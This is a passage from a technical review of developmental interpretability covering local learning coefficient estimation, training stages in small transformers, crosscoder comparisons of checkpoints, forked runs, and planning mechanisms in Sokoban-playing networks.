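| The free energy formula, which implies Bayesian transitions | Theorem, for large samples and under technical conditions |
| SGD noise along a mode peaks before the network has fully learned it | Theorem, for a continuous model of SGD in idealized linear networks |
| Isotropic noise pulls zero-loss solutions towards lower LLCs | Theorem about a proposed limit; convergence of the process unproved |
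| The LLC rises as the loss falls in the toy model | Observed correlation |
| Adam reaches the most probable attention pattern | Observed, with stuck runs left out for linear attention |
| The LLC falls during grokking | Observed correlation |
| Dynamical transitions have Bayesian antecedents | Conjecture |

A Bayesian transition can occur without a dynamical one. Chen and colleagues never saw SGD go from the pentagon to the hexagon, although that is the clearest transition in their posterior samples. They acknowledge that SGD may make this transition with a very low probability per step.

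No theorem guarantees that a dynamical transition has a Bayesian antecedent. The hypothesis that it does is probably false if it covers every possible starting point, because training could start next to a solution that has higher loss and is more complex than the one training moves to next. The hypothesis is more plausible for ordinary small initial weights, which tend to put a network near simple functions. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* still describes the connection between the Bayesian theory and stages in SGD training as conjectural.

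The posterior probability of searching solutions therefore does not establish whether SGD has found one. SGD may not find one even if they dominate the posterior, and it can settle in regions with negligible posterior probability.

Researchers can use the LLC without settling these questions. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a separate Bayesian model, with a bell-shaped prior centred on the checkpoint's parameters. An LLC estimated this way describes the region around a solution that training reached, whether or not SGD samples from the posterior. A jump in the estimate between two checkpoints is evidence that the local geometry changed, but it is not itself a Bayesian phase transition.

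## What has the local learning coefficient revealed in transformers?

Nobody can calculate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a transformer directly, because the definition involves a volume in millions or billions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues proposed estimating it by sampling parameter settings near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average. Most of what researchers have learned about transformers from singular learning theory comes from this estimator and two tools developed from it, refined LLCs and susceptibilities.

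### How the estimator works

Estimation starts at a checkpoint with parameters w*. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) then takes a random walk from there. Each step moves the parameters from w to

w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + random noise of variance ε.

L is the loss on a small batch and ε is the step size. The first term in the brackets pushes the parameters downhill, and the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint with strength γ. The noise stops the walk from settling at the lowest point. The number of examples n and the inverse temperature β appear only as the product nβ, which sets how strongly the loss restrains the noise. After many steps, the estimate is

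λ̂ = nβ × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*).

The losses w² and w⁴, whose LLCs are 1/2 and 1/4, show why this works. If nβ is 20 and we ignore the pull for now, the sampled loss averages 0.025 on w² and 0.0125 on w⁴. Multiplying these averages by 20 gives 0.5 and 0.25.

The pull distorts these values. Both w² and the steeper loss 100w² have an LLC of 1/2, but with γ = 100 the estimate falls to 0.14 for w² and is still 0.49 for 100w². A strong pull therefore makes the estimator count mainly the steep directions, while a weak one lets the walk move to a region with lower loss.

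Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, recommend the smallest γ that prevents such escapes. The step size should be large enough for the estimate to level off before the walk ends, but not so large that the estimate explodes. The theory suggests setting nβ to n/ln n, but they used a much smaller value, calculated from the batch size, because n/ln n needs tiny steps, large batches and long walks. They also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the LLC curve smoother.

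### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined at a local minimum, and a network midway through training is rarely at one. If the loss still slopes, the walk drifts downhill and the average loss can fall below the starting loss. A constant slope g in one direction contributes −(nβg)²/γ to the estimate. With nβ = 20 and g = 0.5, this is −1 when γ is 100 and −0.1 when γ is 1,000. A stronger pull (larger γ) reduces this error but also makes the estimator less sensitive to shallow directions.

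With a sufficiently strong pull toward the checkpoint, Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training. They say they do not yet know why the method works so far from a minimum. One possibility they raise is that it measures the local learning coefficient of a different loss surface, on which the checkpoint is a critical point.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, say that they cannot guarantee the accuracy of LLC estimates in transformers, but they expect the estimates to rank the true values correctly. A correct ranking would be enough to find changes during training.

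### Reliability and cost in large models

Researchers can check the estimator on deep linear networks, because formulas exist for their LLCs. *From Global to Local* (2025) compares sampling methods on such networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Samplers that adapt the step size to each parameter, such as versions of SGLD based on Adam and RMSProp, gave the best estimates. These results are good evidence that the method can work at that size, but a linear network has a much simpler loss surface than a transformer.

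Computing time depends heavily on the number of walks. Hoogland and colleagues spent about 200 GPU-hours on the checkpoints of one language model with 3 million parameters, using 20 walks of 200 steps at each checkpoint. Later runs with fewer walks took about 2 hours each on a TPU, another type of AI chip. The researchers found that computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. With 20 walks per checkpoint, a model with a billion parameters would need around 67,000 GPU-hours for the same number of checkpoints.

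*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that researchers have applied LLC methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters. It also reports a serious problem with the standard sampler in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When a pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough to prevent this, the pull almost entirely determined the samples. Estimates for large models may therefore describe parameter settings that no longer behave like the checkpoint.

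Ji and colleagues instead changed one component at a time and kept only samples that left the predictions nearly unchanged. Within this region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic, so its curvature determined the estimate. The correction for effects beyond curvature was typically 0.03% of the estimate at the setting they checked. In theory, the LLC has the advantage of distinguishing w² from w⁴, but this made almost no difference at this scale.

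### Five stages in a small language model

The best-known LLC results come from two transformers studied by Hoogland and colleagues. The first was a two-layer, attention-only language model trained for 50,000 steps on ordinary text. The researchers smoothed the estimated LLC curve, marked a stage boundary wherever it levelled off, and then looked for changes inside the model and in its predictions. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their paper, lists how much the loss and the LLC changed in each stage.

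| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | Main development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Uses positions and learns common short sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that attend to the previous token form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads form |
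| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

At the end of LM1, the model's predictions were close to those of a bigram table, which gives the probability of each token given the one before it. Until then, removing the model's information about token positions made no difference. In LM2, the model improved on common sequences of three and four tokens, and removing the position information raised the loss.

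During LM2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit also began to read from and write to the same part of the network's activations, but their attention patterns and the model's outputs did not yet show clear signs of induction.

None of the language model's stage boundaries is clearly visible in the loss. Using a second method that tracked the model's outputs instead of the LLC, Hoogland and colleagues found sharp turns near steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of LM2 and LM4. They also trained the model from five different random starts and found LM1 to LM4 every time. In three runs, LM5 split into further stages, but the estimates are noisy late in training.

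The fall in the LLC during LM3 is hard to explain. The loss also decreased, so this stage could have a Bayesian antecedent only if the lower-order terms favoured the earlier solution. Saddle-to-saddle theory does not predict a falling LLC either. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may be responsible.

### A regression model that becomes simpler

The second transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned in-context linear regression. Each input contains pairs of x and y generated by a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the model has to predict y for a new x. The rule differs between inputs, so the model must infer it from the examples in each one.

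In the first stage, LR1, the model learned to answer close to zero every time, which is the best guess when ignoring the examples. In LR2, between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use the examples. In LR3 and LR4, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and the estimated LLC fell sharply.

During these two stages, many weights in the final normalization layer, which rescales activations before the output, went to zero. The output then depended on only a few dimensions of the activations, so many other parameters could vary without changing it. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this accounts for part of the fall in the LLC. They found no significant change in LR5.

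All five random starts went through stages LR1 to LR5. The loss clearly showed the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000, but not the two later ones. Standard curvature measures (the largest curvature and the sum of curvature over all directions) did not show three of the four boundaries.

This is consistent with Ji and colleagues' finding that curvature determined their estimates. A few very steep directions can dominate the sum of the curvatures, whereas an LLC-like count gives every sufficiently steep direction about the same weight. A researcher could therefore miss a stage by summarizing the curvatures badly, even if the full set contained the information needed to detect it.

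The boundaries can also move with human choices about checkpoint spacing, smoothing, the threshold for a plateau, and whether to use an ordinary or logarithmic time scale. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about causes in the final version of the paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, than in its predecessor. They removed "drives" from the title and describe their results as suggestive evidence of a link.

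### Refined LLCs for parts of a model

An LLC for the whole network cannot show which part changed. Wang and colleagues introduced two refinements. For a weight-refined LLC, SGLD changes only the weights of one component, such as an attention head. For a data-refined LLC, they measure the loss on a chosen type of data, such as code, which can differ from the training data.

The researchers applied both to the two-layer language model. The heads' weight-refined curves started out similar and then separated. Clustering the curves by shape produced groups that matched the head types the researchers had identified by other means.

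In the second layer, induction heads and a head that matches brackets had low LLCs, while heads that had memorized many multigrams (common sequences of tokens, possibly with gaps) had high ones. This ranking fits the idea that a general rule takes less information to specify than a long list of memorized phrases.

Wang and colleagues used the data-refined LLC to compare two induction heads. The heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a much higher LLC on code, so the researchers predicted that it had specialized in the kinds of repetition common in code. To test this, they removed each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions suffered most. The results supported their hypothesis, since the predictions that depended on the head with the higher LLC on code involved more punctuation and special characters.

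Wang and colleagues also used refined LLCs to find a multigram circuit. A single head can predict simple multigrams, but complex ones may require coordination between heads in different layers. They expected this coordination to appear around LM3 and to displace some of what the heads had learned about simpler multigrams.

To measure the simpler knowledge separately, they computed a refined LLC on data generated by a one-layer transformer and compared it with each head's LLC on ordinary text. The comparison gave evidence of a circuit that coordinates heads across layers, and other interpretability methods supported this finding. They did not need to know the mechanism beforehand, as they would for a progress measure, but they did need a hypothesis about which data would reveal it.

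### A test against a known circuit

Ji and colleagues tested whether local geometry matches causal importance in Pythia-1B. They first used interventions to identify 26 heads and other components that help the model predict closing brackets. One part of this circuit keeps track of which brackets are still open. Removing this information from the components that write it lowered accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing random information of the same size had almost no effect.

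They then estimated the LLC of each of the model's 144 components. At the final checkpoint, components with higher estimates tended to matter more for the task, with a rank correlation of 0.64. For brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

An LLC-like count of each component's constrained directions was less useful for tracking how a circuit forms during training. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.47 with changes in causal effect for components outside the circuit, but 0.09 for those in it. The researchers attribute the low correlation to circuit components growing stronger along directions that were already constrained, which does not increase the count.

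The sum of a component's curvatures did respond to this growth, and its changes had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in causal effect. But this association was mostly a trend shared by the whole model, since replacing a component's causal effect with the median across all components gave almost the same correlation, 0.50. If a search circuit grew in the same way, an LLC estimate might barely change.

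### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how the region around a checkpoint would respond to a small change in the data. Let h control the data distribution, for example by setting the share of code in it, and let φ be a quantity computed from the parameters, such as the loss on some dataset. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) × (rate of change of the average φ as h changes),

where the average covers parameter settings near the checkpoint, weighted by a local posterior like the one used for the LLC. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* gives an equivalent form that is easier to estimate:

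χ ≈ −Cov(φ, ∂L/∂h).

Suppose there are only two nearby settings, A and B, with equal probability. φ is 1 at A and 3 at B, and raising h increases the loss at B by 0.2 per unit but leaves the loss at A unchanged. The covariance between φ and the loss increase per unit of h is 0.1, so χ is −0.1. Raising h makes B less probable, which lowers the average φ. Researchers can calculate χ from samples drawn on the original data, without retraining the network.

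*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) proposes that a model's susceptibility to a pattern in the data should be near zero until the model develops internal structure sensitive to that pattern. The point in training when the susceptibility moves away from zero would then help date the structure's formation. In principle, the same method could be applied to search by varying the share of mazes that are hard to solve without it, although a better heuristic could also move the susceptibility away from zero.

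In the physical-data paper, a transformer learned to predict the motion of colliding particles. A susceptibility changed sign at about the time the transformer began to handle collisions correctly.

The same paper also tested a prediction on new training runs. Its transformer filled in the sites of a grid one by one. In this task, called percolation, each site is occupied with a certain probability, and the occupied sites must connect the bottom of the grid to the top. Susceptibilities at the sites that had to be occupied suggested that models would learn percolation better from sparser grids. Models retrained with more of the sparse grids learned it faster, and those retrained with more of the dense grids learned it more slowly.

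*Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to choose training data that will encourage or suppress a particular structure. The researchers stunted a structure called the "spacing fin" in a small language model and deliberately grew a similar one for delimiters. In a parenthesis-balancing task, they selected which of two algorithms the model learned by targeting the algorithms' LLCs. The theory behind the method concerns the Bayesian posterior, so its success under SGD gives some support to a link between the posterior and SGD. But the researchers chose the data once, before training, and did not adjust it as the structure formed.

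*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used susceptibilities to study the original language model's development, but it still lists the main changes in LM5 as undetermined.

### Are the stages really discrete?

*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) cites the language model as a case where researchers identified discrete phases. A critic replied in the comments that the phases are only roughly discrete and that multi-component learning explains them, since the model needs positional information before it can learn most sequences longer than two tokens, and previous-token heads before induction heads can work.

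The critic also estimated that known transitions take up more than about 5% of training on a logarithmic time scale. On that scale, LM3 occupies about 2.5% of the 50,000-step run and LM4 about 6.4%. On a linear scale they occupy 4% and 17%, so LM4 in particular is hardly sudden. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

Another objection to the LLC's usefulness is that researchers could have found the same abilities by testing each checkpoint directly. A further objection is that the behaviours that matter most for safety may depend on many parameters and develop through a huge number of tiny transitions, which would blur together in the LLC.

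A mathematician involved in the research replied that these experiments were meant to validate the tool, so they had to use models whose stages other methods could confirm. Refined LLCs were a response to the worry that transitions happen everywhere at once. The mathematician also cited a mid-2023 prediction, based on the free energy formula, that some stages would have a falling LLC and a roughly constant loss. The researchers later found one such stage in the language model and two in the regression model.

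Multi-component learning convincingly explains why induction came after previous-token heads, but it does not obviously predict a fall in the LLC, so the 2023 prediction counts in favour of SLT. The support is only modest because the prediction did not specify when such a stage would occur or what would change inside the model, and because the loss in LM3 was not constant but fell by about 4% of the total reduction. The two accounts are also compatible, since the dependence between components could cause the stages that the LLC detects.

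In the same discussion, a sceptical participant accepted that the LLC could help researchers decide where to look. They doubted that this would work for important behaviours, but said that useful predictions about a model's later behaviour would be a major reason to reconsider.

### No transition predicted in advance

Barez and colleagues consider the match between LLC curves and developmental events the central empirical result of developmental interpretability, but they judge the evidence "largely retrospective". Researchers detected the transitions after training and then matched them to known events. Nobody had used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened, and no such prediction appears to have been published since.

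The retraining experiments with susceptibilities come closest, because the predictions were made before the runs took place. However, the predictions were about how different data would affect learning, not when a new mechanism would appear in a run already under way.

The method of finding stages makes such a forecast difficult. A boundary is a plateau in a smoothed LLC curve, and the smoothing uses checkpoints from both before and after it. During training, a researcher may be unable to distinguish a plateau from noise until the LLC changes again. In the language model, the earliest sign of induction was the growing connection between certain heads during LM2, but the researchers knew which heads to examine only because those heads later formed the circuit.

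## What can be learned by comparing the features of successive checkpoints?

Comparing features can show what a network began to represent between two checkpoints, while a local learning coefficient (LLC) curve can show that the network changed but not what it represents. Researchers break the activations at each checkpoint into features, such as "this noun is plural", and look for features that appear, persist or disappear.

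### Sparse dictionaries

In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the activations at each position in a text are a list of 768 numbers. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model stores more features than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It learns a dictionary of directions, often tens of thousands, and approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few of them:

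x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the list of activations, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero for any token. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

If researchers train a separate dictionary at each checkpoint, feature 500 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 500 in the next. Even two dictionaries trained on the same activations can contain different features.

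### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints. It takes the activations that every checkpoint produces for the same token and combines them into a single strength fᵢ for each feature. But each feature has a separate direction dᵢ(c) at each checkpoint c, so that

x(c) ≈ f₁d₁(c) + f₂d₂(c) + f₃d₃(c) + …

The penalty on a feature is its strength multiplied by the total length of its directions. If a feature does not help to reconstruct a checkpoint, training shortens its direction there to almost nothing. Researchers therefore use the length as a sign of how strongly the feature is present. For two checkpoints, they calculate the relative decoder norm:

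‖d(2)‖ / (‖d(1)‖ + ‖d(2)‖).

A value near 1 means the feature is new, near 0 that it was lost, and near 0.5 that both checkpoints share it. For example, lengths of 0.1 in the earlier checkpoint and 0.9 in the later one give a value of 0.9.

### From word endings to grammar

A new feature may have no effect on the task being studied. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore also measured how much each feature affected the task. They studied subject-verb agreement in versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters each. They chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and in the similarity of middle-layer activations. For Pythia, these were the checkpoints after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens.

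They estimated each feature's indirect effect, which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change if the feature's strength were set to zero. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) is one checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect across checkpoints, ignoring signs. The table gives examples from a crosscoder trained on three Pythia checkpoints.

| Feature | RelIE at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
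|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The important features shifted from particular word pieces to grammatical categories, and they kept changing after accuracy levelled off at about 4 billion tokens. In BLOOM, which is multilingual, several early features worked in only one language. By the last checkpoint, the most important features for number agreement overlapped more between languages, especially those written in the Latin script. Most of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from features for punctuation and parentheses.

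Bayazit and colleagues checked RelIE by removing important features one at a time and measuring the effects. In one agreement task, for Pythia's two earliest checkpoints, these effects had a rank correlation of 0.93 with RelIE and 0.32 with the relative decoder norm. RelIE is usually the better guide to which checkpoint uses a feature, though the decoder norm did slightly better in a few OLMo comparisons. Because RelIE ignores signs, it does not show whether the feature helps or hurts.

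The crosscoder also captured less of the activations at later checkpoints. Replacing the activations with their reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion. Any search that depended on what the reconstruction left out would not appear in the list of features.

### Features through a whole run

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) fitted crosscoders to 32 of Pythia's 154 public checkpoints, spanning whole training runs, for models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present from random initialization. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, after a period in which the model mainly learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Some formed abruptly and others gradually, and most lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

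More complex features tended to peak later, although the correlation was only 0.31. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features appeared mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. The overall pattern held for other random seeds, another text dataset and a crosscoder with only 16 checkpoints.

Ge and colleagues then tested whether the features explained particular abilities, such as subject-verb agreement. In "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to connect "are" to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of phrases like "near the desk". Removing a few dozen features ruined the model's performance on agreement, and keeping only those features largely restored it.

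In one task, the model has to name the person who receives something. For example, it should complete "Ann and Bob met, and Bob handed a book to" with "Ann". Removing the top features hurt performance on this task, but keeping only those features did not restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the task depends on interactions among many features. Search would probably be at least as hard to reconstruct from a short list of features, since it has to build candidates and compare them.

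### Starting each dictionary from the last

*Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents SAE-Track, a method that trains a separate sparse autoencoder at each checkpoint, starting from the weights of the previous checkpoint's autoencoder. A feature therefore keeps the same index from one autoencoder to the next. Reusing the weights also saves computing time. In one Pythia run, the first autoencoder needed 300 million tokens of training, and the later ones needed 5 or 15 million each.

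The method relies on activations changing little from one dictionary to the next. Xu and colleagues prove that one training step changes them by at most ηLG, where η is the step size, G bounds the gradient's size and L bounds how sensitive the activations are to the parameters. But late in that run they used only every fifth checkpoint, or one every 5,000 steps, so the bound on the change between dictionaries is 5,000 times larger there.

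To measure how far a feature has formed, Xu and colleagues take the 25 tokens in context that activate it most at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint, they calculate how similar the activations for these tokens are, and subtract the same measure for random tokens. Features for single tokens scored high from the start, while scores for features of broader concepts rose mostly smoothly. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) instead reports clear thresholds at which features emerge. Ge and colleagues found both gradual and abrupt formation, which seems the most plausible pattern in general. Xu and colleagues' measure starts from the final model's features, so it would miss a feature that formed and later vanished.

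Xu and colleagues also ran the method backwards from the last checkpoint and found the same overall pattern, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact of the order of the checkpoints. Individual features are harder to follow. One feature responded to "firm" in every sense at first, but later only when it meant a company. The feature kept its number, but whether it was still the same feature is partly a matter of definition.

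### When an old feature looks new

A crosscoder can mark an old feature as new, which is the most serious problem with using one to detect new mechanisms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced this error to the standard L1 penalty, which is proportional to how strongly a feature activates and to the length of its decoder vectors. They compared Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, before and after fine-tuning for chat, but the same penalty can cause this error in a comparison of any two checkpoints.

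Suppose that a feature contributes an amount c to the activations on one token, and the crosscoder reconstructs an amount p. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the crosscoder minimizes

(c − p)² + λp.

The best value of p is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.8 and the feature contributes 0.4 at an early checkpoint and 1 at a later one, the crosscoder reconstructs 0 at the early checkpoint and 0.6 at the later one. The relative decoder norm is then 1, which marks the feature as new, although it was already present at 40% of its later strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

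Minder and colleagues call the other error latent decoupling. A shared feature with a length of 0.6 at both checkpoints has a penalty of 1.2 per unit of strength. A "lost" feature and a "new" feature that each have a length of 0.6 and are always active together have the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favour the correct description. They found such pairs, with one feature in each model pointing in exactly the same direction.

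They developed latent scaling to detect both errors. For each supposedly new feature, they calculated the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations. The feature is probably new if the old model's multiple is near zero, but the old model already had it if the two multiples are similar. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 crosscoder had marked as specific to the chat model failed this test.

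The errors were much rarer with BatchTopK, a training method that has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch, so a duplicated feature takes up two of the limited places. Most of the features BatchTopK marked as new passed the test. They also mattered for behaviour. Adding the more chat-specific half of the top-ranked features to the old model's activations closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions at the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half.

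Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 penalty, so some features that seem new in their results may be older. RelIE does not solve this, because if the crosscoder has shrunk a feature's direction to zero at an early checkpoint, removing the feature there changes nothing and its estimated effect is also zero. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong features but is nearly proportional to strength for weak ones, so shrinkage could hide a feature's early stages in their results too.

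Rotation can also make an old feature look new. Around step 1,000, most of the features that Ge and colleagues tracked became almost perpendicular to their earlier directions. A researcher searching a later checkpoint for the old direction would conclude that the feature had vanished. Xu and colleagues found that directions keep drifting even after a feature's meaning has settled. This drift need not affect what the network computes if the layers that use the activations change to match.

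A crosscoder can follow a rotating feature because it learns a separate direction for each checkpoint. This works less well if the feature also becomes active on slightly different tokens. In one crosscoder, Ge and colleagues found three features for repeated text that appeared and vanished abruptly, each in a different part of training. But from step 2,000 on, almost every checkpoint had exactly one such feature, and larger dictionaries split it into more pieces. Someone looking at only one piece might report a sudden transition when the network was gradually refining an existing feature.

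BatchTopK and latent scaling reduce the errors from the penalty, but Minder and colleagues say these methods still cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations. Their crosscoders also failed to reconstruct part of the activations, and over full responses that part accounted for at least as much of the chat model's distinctive behaviour as the part they captured.

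### New connections between old features

Comparing features can also lead to the opposite error, which is to miss a new mechanism because it uses existing features. Suppose a maze network already represents open corridors, dead ends and the exit, and uses them in separate heuristics. Later in training, new connections let it extend two routes and compare them. A crosscoder trained on the layer that holds those features might mark them all as shared by the two checkpoints.

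The result of comparing routes has to affect the activations somewhere, so a later layer might gain a feature such as "the east route is better". But if the network already had a feature for "go east", search could activate it in more of the mazes where going east is correct. On each input, a crosscoder gives a feature one activation strength shared by all checkpoints, so it would have to split "go east" into an old and a new version or leave the difference in its reconstruction error, and neither would clearly look like search.

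RelIE could give a better clue, because a feature's effect depends on what later layers do with it. Suppose the direction for "dead end to the west" has the same length at two checkpoints, but its effect on the next move grows from 0.1 to 0.9. The relative decoder norm is then 0.5, and RelIE is 0.9 for the later checkpoint. This would show that the network had come to rely more on the feature, though a better heuristic could produce the same numbers. Bayazit and colleagues leave the step from single features to circuits for future work.

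Comparing only the components that affect the output could leave fewer to examine, but it could also exclude those used for search. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) broke activations into components at eight checkpoints of each of seven language models. They then selected components for different purposes and fed the reduced activations back into the model. They kept 73.0% of the components (the median across models) to reproduce the activations, but only 6.6% to preserve the model's predictions. Most of the components needed to reproduce the activations therefore matter little for typical predictions. However, if a network searched only on rare, difficult inputs, removing the components it uses for search could have little effect on this test.

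Researchers can also compare the weights directly. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits dictionaries to the unembedding, the matrix that turns a model's last activations into a score for each possible next token, across 32 checkpoints. For Pythia-1B, the largest dictionary explained 86% of the variation in these weights. This method could reveal changes in how the model uses its features to choose a token, but it would not detect new connections between earlier layers.

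### Forked runs

Researchers can also compare networks without a dictionary. In a forked run, they copy a network partway through training and train the two copies to the end with the data in different random orders. If the copies end up with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, the networks on the straight line between them have the parameters

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂,

where α goes from 0 to 1. The barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two copies. If the copies have errors of 8% and 10% and the error peaks at 30%, the barrier is 21 percentage points. Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero.

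Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used forks to find when the outcome of training stops depending on the data order. They treated a barrier below 2 percentage points as no barrier. When they forked larger image classifiers at initialization, networks on the line between the copies did no better than random guessing. The barrier disappeared when they forked ResNet-20, a small classifier, after 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 after about 20%. Training the copies for longer after a late fork made no difference in the two networks where they tried it, so the barrier didn't disappear just because the copies had less time to separate.

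A barrier may also indicate that two networks work differently. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) trained one network on ordinary images and another on images with a small box whose position indicated the correct answer. The second network relied on the box. There was a barrier on the straight line between the two networks, even after the researchers reordered the neurons to match as well as possible. They reordered them because two networks can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order, and averaging them would then mix unrelated neurons. From such experiments, the researchers conjecture that two networks must use different mechanisms if no reordering removes the barrier between them.

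The reverse does not follow. Imagine a network with a parameter w that mixes a procedure for blocking dead ends with a search procedure:

output = (1 − w) × dead-end blocker + w × searcher.

Both procedures give the same moves in every loop-free maze, so any mixture of them does too. The line from w = 0 to w = 1 therefore has no loss barrier, although only one of the two procedures searches. Lubana and colleagues also found curved paths of low loss between networks that used different mechanisms.

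The definition of a mechanism in "Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" limits what a barrier can show about search. The paper calls two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input, such as a new background, leave their performance intact. This identifies what information a network uses, but a network that searches and one that blocks off dead ends might use the same information. A forked run could therefore help to date when training settled on one kind of solution, but researchers would still have to look inside the copies to find out whether either searches.

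### Which models can researchers compare?

Xu and colleagues note that most leading open models come without intermediate checkpoints. Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 have none, whereas OLMo has more than a thousand. The pretraining comparisons described here reach about 7 billion parameters. The memory and computing time that crosscoders need also grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. For a model with a billion parameters, Bayazit and colleagues needed about 6 hours on one GPU to compare two checkpoints and 12 hours for three.

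The companies that train frontier models can save as many checkpoints as they like. Anthropic's researchers introduced crosscoders, and the company has also published a method for tracking how features change during fine-tuning. But no company appears to have published a record of how features change during a frontier model's pretraining.

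## Has anyone watched planning form inside a network?

Researchers have watched parts of a planning process form in small networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. Two teams measured when these parts appeared by examining checkpoints saved during training. The evidence from chess networks and language models comes mainly from finished models. Barez and colleagues point out that most interpretability research treats a trained model as static, which helps explain why records of how planning develops are so rare.

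### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, a player moves around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single move can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and others introduced in 2019. The DRC(3,3) version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It is recurrent, so its activations carry over from one move to the next. Each layer's state has 32 channels, each a map of the board with one number per square. To update a map, the network applies the same small kernel at every square, so information travels about one square per operation.

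The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, in which SGD adjusts the parameters to increase reward and nobody supplies a model of the game or a search procedure. It earned 10 points for solving a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 0.1 for every move. Guez and others found that the trained network solved more levels if they showed it the opening position several times before letting it move. We would expect this from a network that plans, but it is only behavioural evidence.

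### How the network finds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the weights of a DRC(3,3) trained for 2 billion steps. They found that 59 of its 96 channels, which they call path channels, store planned movements. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead.

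The network starts short path segments next to the boxes and the targets. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the segments meet. Kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn a corner, so routes turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.

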